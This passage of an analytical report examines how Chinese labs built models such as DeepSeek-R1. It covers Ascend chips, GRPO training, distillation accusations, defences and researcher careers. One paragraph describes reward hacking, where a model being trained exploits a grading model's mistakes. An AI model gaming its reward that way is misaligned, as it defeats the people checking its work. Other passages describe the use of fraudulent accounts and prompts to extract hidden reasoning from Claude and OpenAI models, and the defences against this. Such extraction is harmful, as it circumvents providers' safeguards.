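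When Meituan announced the model, The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* pointed out that the claims were hard to verify because outsiders could not yet download it. Meituan has since released the parameters, so anyone can test what the model can do, but the parameters do not show which chips trained it. In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 solved 59.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. The run evidently produced a strong model, though it was behind the best American one.

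### DeepSeek's return to Ascend

DeepSeek began preparing to use Ascend more widely about a year after its reported failure. Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) describes software DeepSeek released on 30 September 2026 for calculation and communication on Ascend. Huawei helped develop it, and the two companies worked together on a system that links 128 of the new Ascend 950 chips. Two weeks earlier, Huawei had said it expected customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, which suggests they were not yet doing so.

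Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that one of its new kernels reached 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical speed. The figure is for multiplying matrices under favourable conditions. In a training run, chips also have to move data, wait for each other and do many less efficient operations, so utilisation will be much lower. But a kernel this fast shows that DeepSeek's engineers now know the chip well.

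*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership as an exchange in which Huawei provides chips and basic software, and DeepSeek provides demanding models and engineers who can make the chips useful for them. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. The partnership gives both sides more time to learn from each other than a visit during one troubled training run would. DeepSeek has also published the new software, so other Chinese labs can build on it.

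In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report about DeepSeek's next model, based on industry sources. According to the Russian article *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), V5 would be the company's first large model pre-trained on Ascend from the start. The article lists a link speed of 2 terabytes a second for the Ascend 950DT, about five times that of the 910B. Some of Huawei's methods for dealing with the 910B's slow links may therefore matter less, and DeepSeek will have to find out how the 950DT fails in a long training run.

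DeepSeek's next release for Ascend, in December, was inference code. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the code the company uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers. Running a model constantly for customers can expose faulty kernels and unreliable chips, but it does not test whether thousands of chips can update one model together for weeks.

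## Were reasoning models rediscovered in China or copied?

In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, and DeepSeek probably worked out its own, helped by knowing that OpenAI had succeeded. By 2026, however, several Chinese labs seem to have been training on the outputs of American models, and at least two reportedly slowed down when this became harder.

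### What was public before R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, and that its scores rose with more of this training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, o1 scored 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning but showed users only summaries. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training questions or how it scored the answers.

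Other researchers had already published much of what a rival would need:

- In 2022, a Google team showed that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. Another team improved a model by training it on its own reasoning whenever that led to the right answer.
- In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1.
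- In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, described reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

DeepSeek opened a preview called R1-Lite to the public that same month, about ten weeks after o1, and Alibaba released a reasoning model called QwQ.

Outsiders still did not know which of many possible methods would work at scale. One popular guess was that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade every step of the reasoning. Another was that o1 searched through many possible next steps, as chess programs do. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither had worked well enough. Moonshot reported that it built its model, Kimi k1.5, without either. A lab with a copy of OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to run experiments like DeepSeek's.

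### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, R1-Zero, as an attempt to produce reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any worked examples. The engineers started from the pre-trained version of V3 and repeated these steps:

1. The software gives the model a question in mathematics, programming or logic and tells it to write its reasoning first, then its answer.
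2. The model writes 16 separate answers to the question.
3. A program checks each one. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
4. The software compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.
5. It then adjusts the parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

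The comparison in step 4 gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes only four answers and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, are both 0.5. The two correct answers get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. The software then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, including the reasoning, and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

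If only the first answer had been correct, it would have scored about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been right, or all wrong, none would have differed from the average and the model would have learned nothing. A team therefore needs a sufficiently capable pre-trained model and questions that it can solve only some of the time.

The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the advantage with a second model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. This second model is often as large as the model being trained, and the prediction is hard because a long chain of reasoning may change direction several times. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's average reward instead.

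GRPO also limits how much one update can exploit a change in a token's probability. DeepSeek's engineers made this limit much looser than usual when they trained R1. They found that a tight limit stopped many tokens from contributing to learning, while one that was too loose could make training unstable. Teams usually have to find details like this by experiment.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the engineers took the most common of 16 answers. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

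DeepSeek graded these answers with fixed rules rather than a trained model because its engineers had found that, during long runs, the model being trained learns to exploit a grading model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Fixed rules avoid much of this problem but work only for questions with checkable answers.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. DeepSeek therefore started again from the pre-trained version of V3 and alternated between training it on examples and reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores after each stage on AIME, IF-Eval (which tests following instructions) and Aider (which tests editing code). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, gives the size of the larger set of examples.

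| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME | IF-Eval | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| R1-Dev1 | A few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for using one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
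| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

The few thousand readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, until later training reversed the decline. DeepSeek took the reasoning in the larger set from the best of the model's own answers.

In the last stage, DeepSeek also had to reward answers that no program could check. It had V3 compare pairs of answers and used 66,000 of these comparisons to train a grader for helpfulness. DeepSeek used this kind of grader only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because more training with it could lead to reward hacking.

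R1's final AIME score was only about two points higher than R1-Zero's. The later stages mainly made the model more useful in other ways.

A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in Nature in September 2025. According to its supplement, training R1-Zero and R1 and making the examples took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, the model it started from. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

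### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) soon after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. But a year later, OpenAI had still not explained its claims in detail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

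Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text from other models. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from these indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

Answers on the web may well have helped V3 solve mathematics problems, but they can't have taught it much of o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI did not show that reasoning to users. R1-Zero is better evidence of rediscovery than R1. DeepSeek could have included borrowed reasoning in the examples it used to train R1, but it says it trained R1-Zero from V3 without any examples. R1-Zero still scored almost as well as R1 on AIME.

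This argument relies on DeepSeek's description of its own run, but other teams soon used similar methods on smaller models and saw similar improvements. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Nature that nobody could be completely sure R1 had not used OpenAI's outputs. He thought the replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

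R1's training method meets two of the three tests of indigenous know-how fairly well. OpenAI's recipe was not public, although the general approach was, and DeepSeek had published GRPO before o1 existed. Others also adopted GRPO, including Hugging Face, which added it to its open training software in early 2025. White (2026) visited nine Chinese companies that develop models and reports in *Eight Days in China* that every lab mentioned DeepSeek's innovations, particularly GRPO and its approach to training reasoning. The remaining test is whether staff had worked somewhere that already had the method.

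Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as R1 and scored 77.5% on AIME. Moonshot used a different algorithm but, like DeepSeek, rewarded correct final answers and compared each answer with the average for its group. The two labs may have arrived at similar methods because public research suggested them. They may also have talked to each other or heard the same rumour about OpenAI.

Both labs certainly learned from o1 that the effort was worth making. They also learned from the announcement to use reinforcement learning and to let the model reason for longer. This narrowed the search considerably, as the American disclosure about plutonium had done for the Soviet bomb team.

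### What distillation can transfer

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, says that one model can learn from another's answers, its reasoning, or its judgements about which answers are better. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that labs can use a rival's model to write the thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning needs. Distillation can therefore replace some of the most laborious parts of post-training: collecting good examples, inventing tasks and grading answers.

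The reasoning itself is especially valuable. DeepSeek showed this by training Alibaba's open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples from R1, after which it scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning on the same model, as it had for R1-Zero, the model scored only 47%. The training may not need many examples. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at American universities, trained a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and reported that it beat the preview of o1 on competition mathematics.

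These methods work only if the lab already has a capable pre-trained model. Labs also do not learn how to run a cluster from them. A transcript of Claude, Anthropic's model, solving a programming problem does not show how Anthropic split its own model across chips, recovered from hardware failures or kept the loss stable. To do more than imitate, a lab also has to run its own reinforcement learning, and a large run has many of the same engineering problems as pre-training.

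A lab can still use a rival's model for engineering help. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude to develop internal training infrastructure and to research model design and reinforcement learning. Claude can help write and debug training software, but its answers are unlikely to reveal much about Anthropic's unpublished methods. No source gives examples of what Alibaba learned.

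OpenAI has tested how much the hidden reasoning adds. Its researchers trained two copies of a pre-trained model on another model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only with the most computation tested per answer, and the other copy did better with less.

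OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks. The results also suggest that a lab that can do its own reinforcement learning can make up for much of what it loses when the reasoning is hidden. Since both copies learned from the stronger model, the comparison does not show how either would have done without distillation.

### The accusations of 2026

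Anthropic made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, it said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. In September, it published much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives the February figures and the September ones that Infobae reports.

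| Lab | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in June and July |

The September report also named the phone maker Xiaomi and the computer vision company SenseTime. Two days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had issued an alert accusing six Chinese firms of systematically collecting outputs from American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

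Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and patterns in the accounts' activity. It says other companies had seen some of the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which V3 could have done, but less well. In others, it asked for reworded answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train a model to avoid censored topics.

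The MiniMax case has the clearest link to a particular model. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

The main evidence against Alibaba, according to Exame, was that more than 3,500 accounts used the same fixed prompt, which was designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models.

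Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Infobae reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Forwarding requests could simply have been a way to give customers better answers, but Anthropic alleges that the labs also used the answers as training data, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

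OpenAI's accusation was more cautious. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that on 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users make 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning. The company found related activity among 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together. OpenAI also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. But independent researchers had shown that month that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

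### How much did the labs gain?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a lab gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were few compared with the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero produced during training, but 150,000 well-chosen examples would be a large addition to a set of 800,000 like R1's. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were nearly 190 times the size of that set, enough to matter even if the company threw most of them away. An exchange may also be only part of an example, since an agent may make dozens of requests while working on one programming task.

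Anthropic can see activity on its own service but not what a lab does with the answers. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but that the company could not measure them precisely. Anthropic also competes with these labs and has long supported export controls on chips. In February, it argued that their rapid progress depended to a significant extent on capabilities taken from American models. Its published evidence makes large-scale copying likely but does not establish how much of the progress came from it.

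The labs have said little in response. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published Anthropic's February claims. Moonshot later denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This could be true of K3's pre-training even if Moonshot had used Claude's answers in post-training. Also in July, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

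Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* reports that people at Chinese developers privately acknowledged that distillation was common worldwide and that some Chinese companies might use it more aggressively than American ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the practice as common, noting that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Gemini. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to American models with much less compute. None of these assessments quantifies the gain from distillation.

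The evidence against particular labs also covers only particular periods. Anthropic's September report describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, long after R1 and k1.5 came out. The report suggests that labs which already knew how to train reasoning models later used American models to get better examples, graders and tasks. It gives no reason to think that DeepSeek learned how to train a reasoning model from Claude.

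### Stronger defences and delayed releases

In autumn 2026, both American companies made distillation much harder. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, it had cut the data distillers collected by about 90–99%. It restricted how customers could move Claude's reasoning between accounts, trained filters to recognise attempts to extract it, and closed tens of thousands of accounts. Since late September, it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic says its filters flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

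KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that these are Anthropic's own measurements. They cover only its platform, and distillers could have moved elsewhere.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. It says that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November with stronger safeguards.

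The first signs of an effect on Chinese labs came within weeks. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that the safeguards had slowed that company too, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

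The United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres that month, which makes it hard to separate the causes of any later delay. But the rule took effect only on 19 November and gave existing providers 90 days to obtain licences, so it is unlikely to explain much of a delay that had already begun. These accounts come from anonymous sources, who may prefer to blame American restrictions for problems inside their companies. However, an insider gains little by admitting that a Chinese lab depended on distillation.

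An internal DeepSeek estimate suggests that distillation was saving the company roughly three to six months. SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean account of reporting by The Information, says that a complete block could widen DeepSeek's gap with the best American models from between three and six months to nine. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* applied the nine-month figure to Chinese models in general, but the figure comes from a single source describing DeepSeek's own estimate.

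Staff at Chinese labs told The Information that it was becoming almost impossible to obtain the complete reasoning of the best American models. Their companies have kept their distillation teams and are trying other methods. In one, an American model and the lab's own model answer the same question, and the American model then suggests corrections to the lab model's answer. The lab repeats this to improve its model, using only text that any customer can see.

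## How much know-how came with people and stolen files?

Most people who build large models at Chinese labs seem to have trained in China, and the best-documented theft of American AI secrets has no known link to a leading Chinese model. A few senior researchers brought experience from American universities and companies, but two of the best known joined labs that could already train large models. Smaller leaks are much harder to rule out, because some valuable secrets are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

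### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five research papers. It used OpenAlex, a public catalogue that builds researchers' profiles from their published work, including the universities and companies where they were based. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the 223 people and listed at least one institution for 201. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution at Stanford, which had published the study, extended it to seven papers, ending with V4's.

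| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

The Key Team is the 31 people who worked on every paper, and they have probably mattered most. In the 2026 figures, about two-thirds of them had some experience outside China, compared with just under half of all the authors.

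Much of this experience was brief and academic. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with an American affiliation held it for only one year, and most of the 65 American institutions were universities. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google is the only institution on it that had trained a frontier language model, and only one author had been affiliated with it.

### What a count of authors can miss

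Some of these affiliations probably belong to other people. The list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a cancer centre in Texas and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily merge two people's careers. For example, two AI researchers called Shunyu Yao, whose Chinese names differ only in the last character, left American labs in 2025. One went from OpenAI to Tencent and the other from Anthropic to Google.

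Mistakes like this usually add institutions to a person's record, so the share of authors who never left China may be higher than the studies report. But OpenAlex also misses work that produced no publications, so an engineer who kept Google's clusters running for ten years without publishing would have no link to Google there. People who never left China could still have had contact with a foreign company, since Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998.

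Work experience in the United States may also have little to do with AI. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, interviewed a member of the team that builds the Ling models at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. This person told Lambert they had worked in the United States for 11 years as a software engineer, at Microsoft and the payments company Square, and then run Ant's open-source work for four years before joining the model team. A survey of staff would record the American jobs, but those jobs may have taught this person nothing about training runs.

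A count also gives every author the same weight. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance, alongside 148 researchers and engineers. One former Google engineer who understood large clusters would be half a percent of the 201 authors, but could still save the others months of work. One Russian colleague did this for the Glasgow team measuring sapphire. The studies are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek did not hire large numbers of people from the leading American labs, but they cannot rule out that someone brought an important skill.

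### How many Chinese researchers stay in the United States

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers who then leave. Most of the people in their sample who had been to America were back in China. But the sample is poorly suited to this question because they drew it from people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. That made that result likely and left out Chinese researchers who had stayed at Google or Stanford.

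*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) took a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and tracked the 100 who had done their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them at companies. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere, so most of the know-how these people acquired has stayed on the American side.

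This sample covers only people who published at an academic conference in 2019, so it leaves out many of the engineers who run clusters and everyone who entered the field later. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading researchers at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers were choosing not to go abroad.

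Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in ChinaTalk that a few famous returnees do not amount to a brain drain. She points out that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less compute for trying out new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These are good reasons to doubt that many experienced people will move to China. But a lab can acquire a particular skill without hiring many people, so what the best-known returnees knew and when they arrived still matters.

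### Yang Zhilin, Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, was one of the ten who moved to China. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2019, he was a lead author of two well-known papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, written with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google. Transformer-XL let a model use much longer passages of text, and long inputs later became a speciality of Moonshot's Kimi models.

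Yang's interests evidently carried over, but his American work can't have taught him how to train a model like K2. The largest version of XLNet had fewer than 400 million parameters, while K2 has about a trillion. The Muon optimiser first appeared after he founded Moonshot in 2023, and K2's compressed attention came from DeepSeek. He had also gained experience in China by the time he founded the company. According to Hindustan Times, he went back to help with his former professor's research while deciding whether to start a company. Moonshot was new, so it had no earlier methods for him to change.

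Wu Yonghui is a better test, because ByteDance had already published its methods when he joined. He spent about 17 years at Google, where he led work on machine translation and later worked on its Gemini models. In early 2025, he moved to ByteDance to head basic research at Seed, its AI laboratory. By then ByteDance had already trained on more than 10,000 chips and had published MegaScale a year earlier, so that part of its know-how did not come from him.

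Some of what Wu knew had also reached China through published research. He co-wrote GPipe, a method Google published in 2018 for dividing a model's layers among chips and keeping them busy. The GLM-130B team used a formula from this line of work in 2022. But Wu could have brought much that Google never published, such as which Gemini experiments had failed. Outsiders are unlikely to learn whether ByteDance changed its methods as a result, because it keeps its best models closed.

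As a doctoral student at Princeton, Yao Shunyu was the lead author of ReAct, a 2022 paper on models that alternate between reasoning and using tools. He continued to work on agents at OpenAI, and Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Tencent had released a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters in 2024, so it did not need him to teach it pre-training. Any know-how he brought from OpenAI is more likely to affect how Tencent trains agents. His move also came too late to explain the Chinese models that surprised American observers in 2025.

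### Tang Jie's laboratory at Tsinghua

Both Yang and Yao had studied at Tsinghua before they went to America. The most important place at Tsinghua to learn how to build large models was the laboratory of Tang Jie, the professor behind GLM-130B. Tang did his doctorate at Tsinghua and chose to stay. He later led the Wu Dao project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he spun Zhipu, now called Z.ai, out of his laboratory, and after GPT-3 appeared the company set out to build an equally good model. Hindustan Times quotes a former master's student who described the group as "notoriously intense" and said people sometimes stayed until 3 a.m. to finish experiments.

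The laboratory passed on knowledge through people and papers. As a student, Yang had developed machine-learning methods with Tang, and he co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the GLM design. Two other former Tsinghua researchers founded model companies in Shanghai. Huawei could take sandwich normalisation for Pangu Ultra from the group's published work without hiring Tang's students.

Some conversations also left little public trace. In 2023, the year he founded DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng spoke to Tang, who later told his staff that Liang's way of thinking had impressed him. Nobody has reported what technical advice, if any, they exchanged. Contact like this could have saved DeepSeek some work without bringing in any know-how from abroad.

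Tsinghua had ties to the United States. Andrew Yao, a former Princeton professor, set up its elite computer science class in 2005, and many of Tang's former students took jobs at leading Silicon Valley companies. They could have told old friends what they were learning. But the experience that mattered most for GLM-130B was the months of failed runs that Tang's students went through in China in 2022. People who later moved from this group to other Chinese labs could pass on lessons the group had learned for itself.

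### Students and moves between Chinese labs

Chinese labs also give students much more responsibility than American ones. After visiting most of the leading labs in spring 2026, Lambert reported in Interconnects that a large share of the core contributors were still students. He says OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, do not offer internships. Interconnected (2026), a blog by someone else on the trip, adds that the internships last one or two years and give students full access to data and computing power. Most of these interns came from Chinese universities and had never studied abroad. This fits the Hoover figures and does not rely on OpenAlex data.

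The labs told the visitors that they saw little benefit in hiring professors or people with long careers in related fields, because language models were too new and changing too fast. Universities also benefit from the internships, since they have too little computing power to test their students' ideas. A lab would probably not rely so heavily on students if large runs required decades of experience. But the interns work beside people who have already trained several models, so they may learn through the kind of personal contact Collins described, but within China.

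Researchers also move between labs. Those Lambert met said changing employers was normal, and that many people went wherever the mood was best at the time. Luo Fuli, for example, a member of DeepSeek's Key Team in the 2025 study, joined the phone maker Xiaomi to work on its models. An experienced person can bring a new lab the practical details that DeepSeek's papers leave out.

Such moves may help explain how quickly new labs caught up. In November 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Lambert's estimate that many Chinese companies came close to the best open models in only six months. Lambert also said that some had started working on large models only after DeepSeek's success. Six months is too short to rediscover everything in the earlier labs' papers, but the newcomers could read those papers, download the models and hire people who had worked on similar ones. We can't tell from Lambert's estimate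 which of these helped most.

Lambert found relations between the labs friendly and heard only respect for competitors. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs disagreed in a comment on Interconnects, saying that "tribalism between Chinese labs is real" and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. The comment is anonymous, but its point is reasonable, because Lambert spent only a short time at each lab. Rivalry would make staff less willing to share secrets with friends at other labs, but it would not stop them from taking those secrets to their next job.

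### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice, his work included developing software for the data centres where Google trains its models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account. During this period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and began setting up another, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either.

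Accounts of how much Linwei Ding took vary because they count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the 2025 indictment raised this to more than 1,000. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release about the verdict, refers to over 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, 105 of them containing trade secrets. The 105 is more likely the number of trade secrets, since Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused him of stealing over 100.

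The files described the designs of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, and a network card for moving data between machines. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* calls one part of this software, the Cluster Management System, the "brain" of the data centres because it assigns tasks to machines.

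Such files could teach an engineer a good deal about building a large cluster and keeping its chips in use, but the Justice Department's description doesn't mention learning rates, data mixtures or loss spikes. The documents on Google's chips would have been more useful to a company designing chips than to a lab training on Nvidia's. Some of the other files would overlap with what ByteDance worked out for MegaScale, although Google's software was written for its own machines and would have needed a lot of adapting.

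In November 2023, Ding circulated a document stating that his company, Zhisuan, had experience with Google's platform of 10,000 chips and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He had worked on the software himself, which gave him some of the practical experience needed and made him a more serious risk than a thief with only the files. But he left Google in December 2023 and prosecutors charged him the following March, so Zhisuan had little time to build anything. His lawyers said there was no evidence that anyone had used the material commercially. They also argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that these were not legally trade secrets.

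In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling.

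Chhabria took a harsher view at sentencing on 1 September, calling Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The sentencing guidelines suggested at most six months, but he imposed one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

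The case shows that a Google engineer could copy a large number of sensitive files for about a year. It does not connect those files to DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance or any other lab that has trained a leading Chinese model. It is also a poor guide to how much has been stolen, because a more careful thief might never have been caught.

### Secrets a few lines long

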